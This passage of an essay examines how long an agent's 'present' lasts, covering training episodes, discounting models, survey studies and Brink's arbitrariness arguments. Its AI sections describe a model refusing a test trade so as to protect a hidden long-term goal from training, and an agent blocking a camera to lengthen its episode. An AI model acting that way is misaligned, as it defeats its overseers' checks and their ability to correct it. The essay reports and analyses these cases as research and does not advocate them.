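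A designer can look for goals that extend past the episode by offering the model fewer coins now in return for more after the episode, and adjusting the model whenever it accepts. Carlsmith thinks this can work well on a model that doesn't yet understand its situation, but one that does might refuse the trade to protect its longer-term goal. MONA has a similar limitation, since it removes training's incentive for long schemes but doesn't guarantee that the model has no interest in them.

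Conversely, a model's concern might stay within the episode even if the model has no concept of an episode. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model cares whether its reply is honest but not what the reply leads to. Its concern stays within the episode because of *what* it cares about, so the concern would be the same if the designers moved the end of the episode from ten minutes to twenty.

An agent that does care about "this episode" needs some belief about when the episode ends. Suppose the episode ends at 12:10, but the agent thinks it ends at 12:03. At noon the agent will refuse the gain that arrives after five minutes, even though the gain would fall within the stage it cares about. Correcting its belief would change its choice without changing what it cares about. An agent that doesn't know when the episode ends has to weigh the possible end times.

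The agent may not measure time by the clock. Carlsmith points out that a model might learn to finish its work within 100 clicks or keystrokes, because training always set that limit. If 100 actions take two minutes in training but two days with a slow user, the agent's present grows from two minutes to two days. A designer who thought of the episode as two minutes long would then be wrong about how far ahead the agent cared, even if the agent had learned the training limit exactly.

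### An exact boundary that gives the agent no reason to stop

A computer can end an episode at exactly 12:10, but that doesn't explain why a coin collected at 12:11 should be worth nothing to the agent. The designer may have a good reason for the boundary. *MONA* advises designers to make each step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately, but too short for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. A single turn of dialogue may seem a natural step, but the right length also depends on how capable the agent is and how well people can check its work. If the overseers became better at checking, they could lengthen the step even though nothing about the coins had changed.

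An agent that cares only about the present step can follow the rule that it stop caring when the step ends, but it can't adopt the designer's reason for the rule as its own. The designer wants people to be able to keep AI systems under control. An agent that wanted this too would care about what happens to people after the step ends, so it would not have present-stage concern.

The boundary between episodes looks less arbitrary if a designer erases the agent's memory and resets its surroundings there. But if nothing the agent does now can make a difference after the reset, it doesn't need a special limit on its concern, since a temporally neutral agent would make the same choices. The limit changes what the agent does only if some effects carry over into later episodes. They do in Carlsmith's daily choice, where the agent can help the next day's agent and declines to. The designer's decision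 to call each day an episode hardly gives the agent a reason to decline.

A chess player may have a better reason to stop caring at the end of a game. If all she wants is to win this game, nothing that happens after checkmate can help her. But that limit comes from what she wants, as it does for the model that cares only about an honest reply.

### Episodes on the four tests

Episodes do better on capacity than the specious present, because a designer can make them as long as necessary. An hour is enough to compare the four offers and enjoy a gain that arrives after five minutes. But an episode of a single token gives a language model little chance to compare anything, and a one-step agent has a stake in its choice only if some reward or approval arrives within the step.

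Episodes set from outside also do well on independence, since a designer can set the length without knowing what the agent cares about. Even if training then teaches the agent to care about exactly that span, the boundary doesn't depend on that concern. The exception is an episode whose end the agent can influence, because its length then depends partly on what the agent wants. In the experiment with the camera, the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera made its own episode last longer.

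The main weakness of using episodes to define the present is that their boundaries may not be relevant. The end of an episode can mark a real change, such as the loss of the agent's memory, but later events don't matter any less just because the designer stops counting reward there.

Whether the agent's present has a definite length depends on which concept of an episode we use. If the designer announces that an episode lasts from noon until 12:10, the agent can give a definite reply to all four offers. The incentivized episode may be just as definite, but it is much harder to identify. Krueger and colleagues' agents played the same game with the same one-step limit, yet whether training favoured cooperation depended on the learning method and on how the researchers selected among the agents. For a language model, someone must also choose whether the episode is the token, the reply, the conversation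 or the task, and a model working at noon is usually partway through all four.

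## How much turns on the length chosen

Under the four candidates, the present lasts anywhere from no time at all to most of a working life. A few minutes' difference in length decides whether some agents turn down an enormous gain, but changes almost nothing that other agents do. The effect depends largely on how the boundary of the present moves as time passes, and on whether the agent gives later events no weight or merely less.

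### An offer that improves as it gets closer

Suppose an agent can choose, at minute 5, an act that immediately reduces its welfare by 1 unit and then raises it by 3 units at minute 12. If its present is a rolling ten-minute window, then at minute 0 the window extends to minute 10 and includes the loss but not the gain, so the agent plans to refuse. At minute 5 the window extends to minute 15 and includes both, so the act looks like a net gain of 2 and the agent goes ahead, even though the offer is the same and the agent has learned nothing new.

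This reversal occurs only in agents with windows of seven to twelve minutes. An agent with a six-minute window still can't see as far as the gain at minute 5, so it refuses throughout. An agent with a thirteen-minute window accepts from the start.

The agent can lose units by changing its mind. At minute 0 it would pay half a unit to have the offer cancelled and avoid losing a whole unit. At minute 5 it would pay a unit to have the offer restored. If it didn't foresee the second payment, it will have spent one and a half units to end up back where it started.

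With a fixed block, the agent does not reverse its plans before the block ends. If the block runs from minute 0 to minute 10, the agent counts the act as a loss of 1 at both times and refuses. If the block runs to minute 15, the agent counts the act as a gain of 2 at both times. The length of the block therefore still determines what the agent does.

A sharp rolling window is a poor model of ordinary temptation, because it reverses preferences in the opposite direction from the one economists usually study. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. They become less patient as the money gets closer. An agent whose window reaches just past day 30 would at first prefer the $100, because the $110 lies outside its window, and would switch to the $110 a day later.

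An agent could try to avoid reversals by predicting them. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), which finds reversals even in a simple investment problem, argues that such prediction undermines the idea of a moving horizon. To predict what I will do tomorrow, I have to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is a day later than today's. I may as well adopt that horizon now, and repeating this step pushes the horizon into the distant future. That is reasonable advice for an investor who wants a consistent plan, but an agent that cares only about its present stage can use the gain at minute 12 to predict its choice at minute 5 without giving that gain any weight at minute 0.

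### A stage that may end at any moment

So far the agent has known exactly when its present stage will end. Suppose instead that the stage could end at any moment, as a train of thought can when the phone rings. Let λ be the hazard rate, the chance per minute that the stage ends, given that it hasn't ended yet. If λ is constant, the probability that the stage is still going after *t* minutes is exp(−λ*t*), and the stage lasts 1/λ minutes on average.

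Since nothing after the stage matters to the agent, it multiplies a gain *t* minutes away by the probability that the stage will last that long:

expected weight = 1 × exp(−λ*t*) + 0 × (1 − exp(−λ*t*)) = exp(−λ*t*)

This is exponential discounting, the standard way in economics and computer science to give later rewards less weight. Lattimore and Hutter note a similar justification for it, in which an agent has a fixed chance of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens after its death. Here the stage the agent cares about can end without the agent dying.

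With λ at 0.1 per minute, the average stage lasts ten minutes. A gain five minutes away keeps about 61 per cent of its weight, and one 30 minutes away keeps about 5 per cent. Under a sharp ten-minute limit, the first would keep all its weight and the second none. At noon, the agent with the random stage accepts the five-minute offer only if the gain is at least 1.65 times the cost. It would also accept a gain eight hours away, but only if the gain were about 700 billion billion times the cost.

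The earlier contrast between present-stage concern and ordinary impatience is therefore hard to see in behaviour. An agent that cares about nothing beyond its stage, but doesn't know when the stage will end, makes the same trade-offs as one that cares about its whole future and discounts it steeply. New information would separate them. If both agents learned at noon that the stage would end at 12:03, the first would lose all interest in a gain at 12:05, and the second would have no reason to change its mind. (The boundary in this example is perfectly sharp and the agent is only uncertain where it falls, so this is different from a vague boundary.)

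Randomness also removes the reversal. With λ at 0.1, the act that brings a loss of 1 at minute 5 and a gain of 3 at minute 12 is worth about 0.30 at minute 0 and 0.49 at minute 5. Both values are positive, so the agent favors the act at both times. Between minute 0 and minute 5, its weights for minutes 5 and 12 grow by the same factor, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency requires.

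Any single block with an uncertain end has this advantage if the agent keeps its estimate of the end up to date. For instance, the stage might be equally likely to end at any time in the next twenty minutes. A constant hazard is special because the prospect looks the same from every moment. After a stage has lasted an hour, its expected remaining time is still ten minutes, just as a ten-minute rolling window always has ten minutes to run. The economist Robert Strotz proved in the 1950s that exponential weights are the only ones that can look the same from every moment without causing reversals. With other weights that look the same from every moment, as *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) explains, the rate at which someone would trade a benefit on one future date for a benefit on another changes merely because time has passed.

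When stages are fixed blocks of time, the start of each new block suddenly gives weight to times that had none. Random stage lengths help with this problem. If one random stage ends without warning and another begins with the same hazard, the new stage ranks the remaining options exactly as the old one did, so the change of stage doesn't affect what the agent does.

The hazard must stay the same, however, or the agent must allow for changes in advance. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents that apply their current rate of discounting to the whole future, even though the rate changes. Such an agent can make a plan at one step and abandon it at the next because it has become more short-sighted. If the hazard in the example above doubles to 0.2 at minute 5, the act is then worth about −0.26, and an agent that had planned on a constant hazard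 of 0.1 backs out. If it had expected the hazard to double, it would have refused from the start.

### Giving later welfare a fraction of its weight

To explain why people overspend, the economists Harris and Laibson (2012), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, model a person as a sequence of selves. A self's present is the period during which it controls what the person does. Each present has a random length because it ends with constant hazard λ, and a new self then takes over. Each self also cares somewhat about what happens after its present ends.

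Each self gives full weight to welfare during its own present and a fraction β to welfare after it. It also discounts everything at a steady rate ρ, which is usually small. The expected weight at time *t* is then

exp(−ρ*t*) × [exp(−λ*t*) + β(1 − exp(−λ*t*))]

The first term in the square brackets covers the possibility that the present is still going, and the second covers the possibility that it has ended. Setting β to 1 removes the distinction between present and future. Setting it to 0, which Harris and Laibson don't allow, produces an agent that cares only about its present stage. The table compares three agents, ignoring ρ.

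| Time until the gain | Weight with a sharp ten-minute stage | Weight with a random stage averaging ten minutes, β = 0 | Weight with the same random stage, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Five minutes | 100% | 61% | 80% |
| Thirty minutes | 0% | 5% | 52% |
| Eight hours | 0% | Almost 0% | 50% |
| One year | 0% | Almost 0% | 50% |

The second column of weights differs from the first only for gains within the first hour or so, while the third also differs for everything later. An agent with β at 0.5 will accept a gain a year away if it is more than twice the immediate loss.

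Suppose the boundary of the present is sharp and an agent gives weight β to everything beyond it. The length of the present then affects its response to the offers at noon only when the gain is between one and 1/β times the cost. The agent refuses smaller gains and accepts larger ones wherever the boundary falls. The range extends to twice the cost when β is 0.5 and to ten times the cost when β is 0.1. It grows without limit as β approaches 0, and an agent with present-stage concern can lose a gain of any size because its present was slightly too short.

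An intermediate β also brings back preference reversals. With β at 0.5, an agent that can have 10 units now or 12 units in ten minutes takes the 10, because the later gain is worth only about 8.2 to it now. A day in advance, it gives both times a weight of almost exactly 0.5 and so prefers the 12. It therefore plans to wait but takes the 10 when the time comes, like the people in Lattimore and Hutter's example. Agents with β at 0 or 1 avoid this because their weights are exponential. Caring a little about the future is enough to make the agent inconsistent, but that is hardly a reason to prefer not caring at all.

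### Letting the present shrink

Harris and Laibson then let λ grow without limit, so that the average length of the present shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the current instant has a weight of 1, and every later time has a weight of β exp(−ρ*t*). This agent still has definite preferences, unlike the earlier instantaneous agent, which was indifferent between ecstasy and agony.

To see why, suppose the present lasts a very short time, ε. Spending slightly faster during the present brings some extra pleasure but leaves slightly less money for later. The gain and the loss are both proportional to ε, so ε cancels out when the agent compares them. The agent spends at the rate where the satisfaction from one more dollar now equals β times what that dollar would be worth to its later selves. It overspends because it undervalues those later selves, but how much it overspends hardly depends on ε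 once ε is small.

The model avoids the earlier difficulty about delayed relief because it treats spending as enjoyable the moment it happens.

Harris and Laibson also show that two ways of counting selves lead to the same choices. In the first, a self lasts for a random period and then hands over to another. In the second, a new self appears at every instant, and each uses the expected weights in the formula above. The choices are the same because a self in the first version never disagrees with itself during its time in control. An economist can therefore predict what the person will do without deciding which description is correct.

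### Presents of two weeks or less

In *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, Laibson and Maxted (2023) simulated a household's finances to look for a point beyond which shrinking the present makes little difference. The household earns a steady income, faces random shocks such as medical bills and broken appliances, and decides how much to spend in each period. The current period is its present, and it gives everything later a fraction β of its usual weight. Economists often make this period a year or three months, to match their data or for convenience.

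Laibson and Maxted varied the length of the present while keeping the household's circumstances the same. They found that presents of up to about two weeks led to almost identical spending, while longer ones could produce bizarre results. With β at 0.5 and a present of one year, giving some households an extra penny would make them cut their spending for the year by about 40 per cent.

This happens because each self tries to manipulate the next. A household that expects to overspend next year may save more this year if that will bring its wealth to a level at which next year's self behaves better. A penny can be enough to make this worthwhile. Because later selves do the same, small kinks in behaviour turn into large jumps.

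Shorter periods make such manipulation difficult. In the simulation, the random shocks over a year are typically about a third of the year's income. Over two weeks, they are about 1.7 times that period's income, because good and bad luck have less time to cancel out. A self that controls only two weeks of spending can't precisely manipulate its successor when the shocks are that large. For a household with no random shocks, Laibson and Maxted could construct sudden jumps in spending however short the periods were.

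They measure error as the average squared difference between a household's spending and that of a household whose present lasts only an instant. The square root gives a typical gap, shown here as a percentage of average annual income.

| Length of the present | Gap when β = 1 | Gap when β = 0.5 | Gap when β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 9% | 56% | 159% |
| About ten weeks | 2% | 22% | 279% |
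| About five weeks | 1% | 7% | 197% |
| About two weeks | 1% | 3% | 90% |
| About one week | 1% | 2% | 20% |

The two-week threshold depends on β, on how much risk the household faces, and on how much it dislikes swings in spending. With β at 0.5 and shocks half as large, for example, a two-week present still gave noticeably different results, and the threshold fell to about a week.

Selves' attempts to outwit one another don't explain all of the difference. Laibson and Maxted also simulated naive households, which wrongly believe that their later selves will be perfectly consistent and so have no motive to manipulate them. With a year-long present, these households' spending was just as far from the limit, but with a five-week present the gap was almost gone.

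Laibson and Maxted point to experiments in which people's sharp preference for "now" fades over minutes or days. Those lengths are all well within the range where the choice hardly matters. Whether the present lasted ten minutes or a day would make no visible difference to the savings of a household of this kind, let alone which laboratory estimate of the specious present was right. The length could still matter for choices that play out over about as long as the present itself. For example, an agent with β at 0.5 would accept an immediate loss for a gain 1.5 times as large five minutes later if its present lasted ten minutes, but not if it lasted three seconds.

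None of this applies to an agent with β at 0. It has no reason to leave anything for later selves, so it spends all the money it can within its present. A year's income in the bank lasts it a year if its present is a year, two weeks if its present is two weeks, and an hour if its present is an hour. The rate of spending rises without limit as the present shrinks, so the agent's behaviour never settles as the present gets shorter. The table already suggests this, since the range of harmless lengths narrows as β falls. The length is unimportant for the household because the household cares about its future, even if only half as much as it should.

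### Where people say the present ends

Economists had written about people's special treatment of the present for decades without saying how long it was. Jang and Urminsky, in *Cross Period Impatience*, observe that earlier research on the subject neither defined "the present" precisely nor tried to identify it. The researchers Hal Hershfield and Sam Maglio simply asked people, in a series of studies described in UCLA Anderson Review's *When Does the Future Begin?*

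Most people in Hershfield and Maglio's studies thought the present was short, commonly a day or less, but about 22 per cent said it lasted a month or more. One kind of question asked people to choose among nine answers, starting with "right now" and "1 second to 1 minute from now". The other showed a line of 30 dots running from the present to the future and asked people to mark where the present ended and where the future began. On average, they marked the end of the present at the seventh dot and the start of the future at the twelfth, with a gap between them that was neither.

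To test whether these answers were stable, the researchers asked 508 people the questions, then asked 307 of them again after two weeks and 187 after three months. People's choices among the nine answers correlated with their original choices at 0.73 after two weeks and 0.68 after three months. The typical person moved by at most one step. Answers to the dots question were less stable, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.39.

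People's answers to the two questions matched each other less well, with a correlation of only 0.33 when the same people answered both in one sitting. Someone may answer each question fairly consistently without having one settled view of how long the present lasts.

In a follow-up, 198 participants classified their own reasoning about when the present ends. A little over half had relied on a sense of time as continuous, about a fifth on intuition, around 16 per cent on an event, and 6 per cent on their lifetime. Those who thought of events or lifetimes tended to say the present ends later.

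Hershfield and Maglio then asked people to imagine having $1,000 left after paying their bills, and to divide it between something fun to use immediately and long-term savings. Among 141 participants, those who thought the present ended sooner tended to put more into savings, with a correlation of about −0.22. In a larger sample of 524, the correlation was −0.12, which is very weak. It was weaker still, and no longer statistically significant, after the researchers controlled for personality and general attitudes to time.

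Experiments provide better evidence that the perception affects the choice. Hershfield and Maglio showed students diagrams in which the present was either short or long and its edge either sharp or blurred. They then offered the students a lottery for a $25 gift card and let them choose between one for an electronics shop and one for a savings account. Nearly 55 per cent of those who saw a short present with a sharp edge chose the savings card, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw a short present with a blurred edge and about 45 per cent in each of the groups that saw a long present. The researchers think a short present encourages saving because it seems more sharply divided from the future.

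In the offers at noon, a longer present makes the agent more willing to give something up for later, but here it makes people less willing. The agent makes the sacrifice in each noon offer immediately, so lengthening the present can only bring more of the gains into it. Spending $1,000 on something fun also brings a benefit that may come a little later, such as a concert at the weekend. Suppose the concert is worth 10 units, the savings will eventually be worth 15, and β is 0.5. If the present ends today, both benefits lie beyond it, so the person compares 5 with 7.5 and saves. If the present lasts a month, the concert gets its full weight, so the person compares 10 with 7.5 and buys the ticket.

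An agent with β at 0 would also go to the concert if its present lasted a month, but if its present ended today, it would have no preference between the concert and the savings. Hershfield and Maglio's participants put an average of more than $700 of the imaginary $1,000 into savings in both samples, so they clearly cared about what happened after the present, wherever they thought it ended.

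## The argument that every boundary is arbitrary

None of the four candidates for the length of the present explains why concern should stop where the present ends and not a minute later. The philosopher David Brink argues that no boundary inside a life could explain this any better. He made the argument in "Rational Egoism and the Separateness of Persons", a chapter of *Reading Parfit* (1997), and restated it in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*.

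### Brink's dilemma

Going to the dentist for a check-up is unpleasant now and useful later. Brink thinks it is rational because the person who puts up with the check-up is the same person who later has healthy teeth. A critic might object that the part of me in the dentist's chair is not the part that benefits, so it gets no more out of the exchange than I would get from a sacrifice for a stranger. Set out in steps, Brink's reply runs as follows:

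1. If what I have reason to do depends on the interests of my present part, nothing stops us from dividing my life into ever shorter parts until we reach an instant.
2. An instant is too short to act or to receive the benefits of earlier actions, so nothing can compensate it.
3. If we stop dividing sooner, we have segments. Segments overlap, so every moment belongs to indefinitely many of them.
4. To decide whether someone has received compensation, we need to know exactly who that someone is.
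5. So the interests of my present part can't determine what I have reason to do.
6. The most salient of the overlapping segments is the longest one, the whole person.
7. So what I have reason to do depends on the interests of the whole person.

Suppose that an act at noon costs the agent 1 unit of welfare at once, brings 3 units at 12:10, costs 4 units at 12:25, and brings 10 units a year later. Three short segments of the agent's life all contain noon, but the act affects them differently:

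| Segment | Effects that fall within it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 11:50 to 12:05 | −1 | −1 |
| 11:55 to 12:15 | −1, +3 | +2 |
| 11:58 to 12:30 | −1, +3, −4 | −2 |
| The whole life | −1, +3, −4, +10 | +8 |

One of the short segments gains and the other two lose. When a segment starts also matters. If the agent did a friend a favour at 11:52 and the friend returned it at 12:02, only the segment that began at 11:50 both did the favour and got something back. The other two benefited without having done anything to earn it.

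Brink compares the segments of a life to the strands of a rope. We can recognise the strands, but the rope stands out more. People care about what sort of person they are and what sort of life they have, and they can judge whether they have succeeded only over a whole life. Even their smaller aims require segments to cooperate, as people in a group do. Segments have to share one body, and they are more reliable partners for each other than other people are.

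Brink argues that a whole person can act at noon even though most of the person lies in the past or the future, since a segment is not "all there" at noon either. A nation can go to war although most of its people neither fight nor make the decisions, because certain people act on its behalf. In the same way, the present self can act on behalf of the whole person.

### Whether overlap leaves concern without a subject

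Overlap alone doesn't make anything indeterminate. A kitchen overlaps indefinitely many regions of the house, such as the half of the kitchen nearest the door plus a metre of hallway. The word "kitchen" still refers to one room, because of what people use that room for.

A start and a function might pick out a segment in the same way. The agent-stages in *Prudence and Perdurance* are segments picked out by their function, which is to deliberate and act. Brink's second premise helps to defend them. If an instant is ruled out because it can't act, we have a reason to stop dividing a life once its parts are only just long enough to act. But this sets only a minimum length, and doesn't explain why concern should reach no further. The novelist at noon is also writing a sentence, a chapter and a book, and each of these functions could pick out a different segment.

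The agent could name a segment. "The stage that begins at noon and ends at 12:10" refers to exactly one period, however many others overlap it, and gives a definite answer about the act in the table. If a gain that arrives at 12:10 counts as part of the stage, the agent gains 2 units and should go ahead.

The problem can also be avoided because Brink's argument is about *whose* interests give an agent reasons, whereas present-stage concern limits *what* the agent cares about. A whole person could care only about what happens by 12:10, just as a whole person can care about only one of their children. The subject of the concern would then be the person and its object would be the ten minutes, both of which are definite. The person who makes the sacrifice at noon would also be compensated, since they receive the 10 units next year, even though they don't care about them now.

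Because the segments overlap, a defender of present-stage concern has too many to choose from. Choosing one would settle what the agent cares about, but the serious objection is that the choice is arbitrary.

### The principle against arbitrary differences

That complaint needs a further premise, which Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* attributes to the philosopher Meghan Sullivan: at any given time, a prudentially rational agent's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences. Philosophers have used it mainly against near bias, the preference for having good things soon and bad things later.

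In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2024) counts a difference between two things as arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. On this definition, the principle doesn't rule out preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla, because people with that preference usually enjoy the taste of chocolate more, and that is a reason to choose it.

An agent whose present ends at 12:10 has no such justification. It cares about a cramp at 12:09 but not about an equally painful cramp at 12:11. If the two-minute difference is no reason to care about one and ignore the other, the agent's concern is irrational. This argument doesn't rely on claims about instants, overlapping segments or compensation, so it would still work if Brink's dilemma failed.

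The agent also cannot avoid the argument by letting its concern fade at a steady rate. Greene says the principle rules out any discounting of welfare based on when it occurs. Using it to defend a constant discount rate, he says, would be like using an anarchist's case against all taxation to defend a flat tax.

Adding a good reason for the boundary doesn't make it less arbitrary either. The philosopher Craig Callender had objected that nobody's preferences depend on time alone, since things like ageing always play a part. Greene replies that the principle still applies if nearness in time influenced the choice, as when you choose one cookie now over two tomorrow partly because it is more certain and partly because it comes sooner. By the same reasoning, an agent can't defend a ten-minute boundary by pointing out that the next ten minutes are easier to predict, and some of the gains it ignores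 may be certain to arrive anyway.

In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, Latham and colleagues (2023) distinguish arbitrariness arguments from "upshot" arguments, which try to show that a preference can leave the agent worse off. An upshot argument would apply to the agent that paid to cancel an offer and then paid again to restore it, because that agent had a rolling window. An agent that cares only about one fixed block is more like Garfield, in an example of Podgorski's, who hates pain on Mondays, whether they are past, present or future. The passing of time doesn't change how much Garfield minds a pain on a particular day, so nobody can exploit him by waiting for him to change his mind. If there is something wrong with caring only about one fixed block, it is probably that the preference is arbitrary.

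Many philosophers who call near bias arbitrary still think it is rational to prefer that a painful operation be over rather than still to come, because they hold that the past differs from the future in some important way. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that anyone who rejects near bias should also reject this preference and be neutral about all times. A defender of present-stage concern could respond that if it can matter whether a pain is past, then its position relative to now is sometimes relevant. That is fair, but the supposed difference between past and future falls at the present moment, so it doesn't support drawing a line ten minutes later.

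### Whether a limit on concern needs a reason

The strongest reply is that people have to start by caring about something, and this basic concern needs no justification. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. On Hume's view, a desire can rest on a false belief, and people can choose poor means of satisfying it, but what they want for its own sake can't be contrary to reason. An agent that cares only about the next ten minutes might have no false beliefs and pursue its aims perfectly.

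Sullivan treats the principle as an elementary requirement of consistency, but Podgorski thinks this is a mistake. My preferences conflict if I prefer apples to oranges, oranges to bananas, and bananas to apples, but not if I simply prefer apples to oranges for no reason. The principle requires preferences to be justified, which is much more than requiring them to be coherent. Someone who thinks rationality requires only coherence can therefore reject it, and the agent with a single fixed block is coherent.

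A less extreme view than Hume's is enough. The philosophers Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argue that some grounds for a desire are rationally neutral, meaning that they give no reason for or against it. They think a desire held on such grounds is permissible, much as an act is morally permissible if nothing counts against it. An agent could then limit its concern to ten minutes without having to show that ten was better than eleven.

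Some views would even let an agent's concern create its own reasons. On a simple theory of well-being, it is good for people to get what they want. If Garfield wants his pain to fall on a Tuesday, it is better for him in one respect when it does, so he has a reason to prefer it. Podgorski finds this odd, since the original preference can't be based on a reason that it creates. But he suggests that Garfield could begin with a groundless preference and later hold it because of the benefit it now brings. Applied to present-stage concern, this would make every boundary rational once an agent had adopted it, but it wouldn't help an agent choose one in the first place.

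Podgorski concludes that the argument from arbitrariness is the best one available against a preference like Garfield's, and that the case against near bias is about as strong. The argument from arbitrariness succeeds only if we reject a family of popular views about reasons and desires. Podgorski leaves readers to decide whether to give up the argument or those views. Parfit gave up the views because he found it obvious that someone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational.

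A defender who accepts that concern needs reasons might say that an agent can choose a boundary and then keep it, as people do with deadlines. An editor who asks for articles by five o'clock on Friday has no reason to prefer five o'clock to ten past. But the printer needs a definite time, and once the writers have planned around five o'clock, the editor has a good reason to keep it. Choosing arbitrarily can also be rational, as when a shopper facing two identical tins of soup just takes one.

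The comparison works well as an answer to the charge that present-stage concern has no definite content, but less well as a justification. The editor needs a deadline because the magazine goes to press afterwards, and an agent that cares only about its present has no purpose of that kind. The two tins of soup are also equally good, whereas a ten-minute present and an eleven-minute one differ by whatever happens in the eleventh minute, which could be agony. An agent that minded the agony would have a reason to choose the longer present, while one that didn't would already have a limit on its concern and so have nothing left to choose.

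### Person-like parts

The argument from overlap may prove too much. Brink accepts that a person is itself a segment, the longest in a life. The whole person is therefore one of the indefinitely many segments that contain noon. If overlap makes it impossible to tell which segment should receive compensation, it is unclear why the longest should be an exception. Persons don't always have clear limits, either. Parfit (1993) claims that if I divided into two people, the question of what would happen to me would have no answer.

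The philosophers Eric Olson and Mark Johnston have made the overlapping segments look like serious rivals to the person. If people have temporal parts, many of those parts are very like people. Olson calls them "subpeople" and Johnston "personites". *Prudence and Perdurance* illustrates the worry with someone who spends three months painfully learning to swim so as to enjoy a month on the Great Barrier Reef. A subperson that ends just before the trip does all the work and never sees the reef, so prudence seems to require it to make a sacrifice for somebody else.

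Register (2023), in *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, describes the same problem in reverse. A reckless driver who injures someone owes them compensation. If the driver pays a year later, so do countless personites that came into existence after the crash and injured nobody. We ordinarily assume that the driver is the only one there whose interests count. Johnston calls this assumption "ethical singularity", and it is hard to defend. We usually say that persons matter because they can think, feel and care, but a personite shares the driver's brain and does these things too.

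We could privilege the person by saying that nothing counts as an agent while it is part of a larger agent. Sider takes this view of consciousness, on which a large part of a conscious being isn't a second conscious being. Dietz points out that a five-year segment would still have everything else that agency requires. We could call having these other features "agency*" and ask why agency should matter and agency* should not. The restriction settles which things we call agents but doesn't explain why the longest one should be the focus of concern.

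Register's own solution is that something matters in the way persons do when a pattern of self-concern is directed at it. When I stub my toe, the pain, the urge to pull back and my sense of the toe as mine are all directed at me, not at my brain or at a part of me that began last Tuesday. In *Self-Making and Subpeople*, Kovacs likewise holds that people's beliefs about themselves help determine where they begin and end. These accounts may explain why ordinary people should count as one person each. But for an agent whose self-concern has always been directed at ten-minute stages, they seem to imply that the stages are what matters. The length of the present would also depend on the agent's pattern of care, which the test of independence was meant to rule out.

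Someone who denies that people have temporal parts can avoid the problem, and Brink remarks that this denial would hurt the critic of prudence more than the prudent person. The critic could no longer object that the present part never gets its reward, though a person could still care only about the next ten minutes.

The remaining option is salience, but what stands out depends on our interests. A rope-maker repairing a frayed rope, for example, looks at the strands. Dietz gives a case in which the segments of a person are more salient than the person. If you travelled back in time and played a two-player card game with your younger self, it would be natural to treat the two of you as separate agents. Dietz also quotes Brink's remark that segments must cooperate to carry out long projects. Brink takes this cooperation as a reason to focus on the whole that the segments make up, but Dietz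 takes it as a reason to regard the segments as agents in their own right, since we normally speak of cooperation between separate parties.

Overlap is therefore a weak argument against a ten-minute boundary when it comes from someone whose own concern stops at the end of their life, though none of this makes such a boundary reasonable.

### What would follow from an arbitrary boundary

Brink's dilemma and the principle about arbitrary differences could lead to the conclusion that present-stage concern has no definite content, that it is irrational, or that it should widen to the whole life. The premises that support one of these conclusions don't always support the others.

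The conclusion that present-stage concern has no definite content depends on the claims that segments overlap and that nothing singles one out. It is the weakest of the three conclusions, because an agent can name a segment. It also fits badly with the charge of arbitrariness, because an agent's boundary can't be in an arbitrary place unless it is somewhere.

To show that present-stage concern is irrational, a critic needs both the principle and the claim that being inside the stage gives no reason to care. Overlap doesn't matter here. The second claim looks secure for every boundary considered so far, except possibly the instant and the end of one of Strawson's short-lived selves, so the dispute is mainly about the principle. Greene thinks the whole debate depends on whether we can ever criticise people's preferences. If we can, he says, we should be temporally neutral.

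Even a critic who wins that dispute hasn't shown that the agent should care about its whole life. An agent that learns it has no reason to treat 12:09 and 12:11 differently could start caring about 12:11 or stop caring about 12:09. Caring about nothing isn't arbitrary in the relevant sense. To show that the agent should care about more, the critic has to add that the pain at 12:09 gives it a reason to avoid that pain. That is plausible, and since the pain at 12:11 is just as bad, it should give the agent a reason too.

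There are also several ways to widen concern to the whole life. Brink notes that if we treated the parts of a life as we treat separate people, we wouldn't favour the present part. We would have to be fair to all the parts, and views differ on what fairness requires. Suppose one plan gives three decades of a life 9, 9 and 2 units of welfare, and another gives each decade 6. Of two agents that care about the whole life, a temporally neutral one that adds up welfare chooses the first plan, which has the higher total, while one most concerned about its worst decade chooses the second.

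Brink argues for stopping at one life on the grounds that the parts of a person's life are all equally parts of it, while other people's lives are not. Parfit (1973) had criticised this sort of reasoning by comparing the parts of a life to relatives. In a sense, all my relatives are equally my relatives, but some are much closer than others, and I needn't leave as much to a distant cousin as to my children. Brink answers that my estate is the wrong example because it belongs to me. If it belonged to the whole extended family, equal shares would be right, and a life belongs to the whole person. This answer works only if we already accept that the whole person's interests set the agent's reasons, so it again depends on salience.

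If it is arbitrary to care less about a pain because of when it happens, it may be just as arbitrary to care less because of whose it is. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argues that a person who ignores other people fails to see themselves as one person among others, just as a person who ignores the future fails to see the present as one time among others. Podgorski observes that whose pain it is isn't part of what the pain is like, yet few people think it irrational to care more about their own child's pain than about a stranger's. If that partiality is reasonable, a difference in position can sometimes justify a difference in concern, and the critic has to explain why a difference in time never can.

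Brink again appeals to compensation. I am compensated when I make a sacrifice for my own future, but not normally when I make one for a stranger. This is a good reason not to expect a self-interested person to become an altruist. It is less clear that it should persuade an agent that cares only about its present stage, since that agent can expect a benefit next year and see no reason to want it. If the critic says that a benefit next year matters simply because it is good for someone, a benefit to a stranger should matter for the same reason.

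The comparison with nations also applies to wholes larger than a person. If my present self can act on behalf of a temporally extended person, it can also act on behalf of a family or a country, which I am also part of. Dietz argues that recognising segments as agents would strengthen the case for thinking that groups have reasons for action. If an agent gave up its ten-minute boundary because it was part of a larger whole, the same argument would apply to the boundary of its life.

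## Whether a vague boundary pushes concern outward

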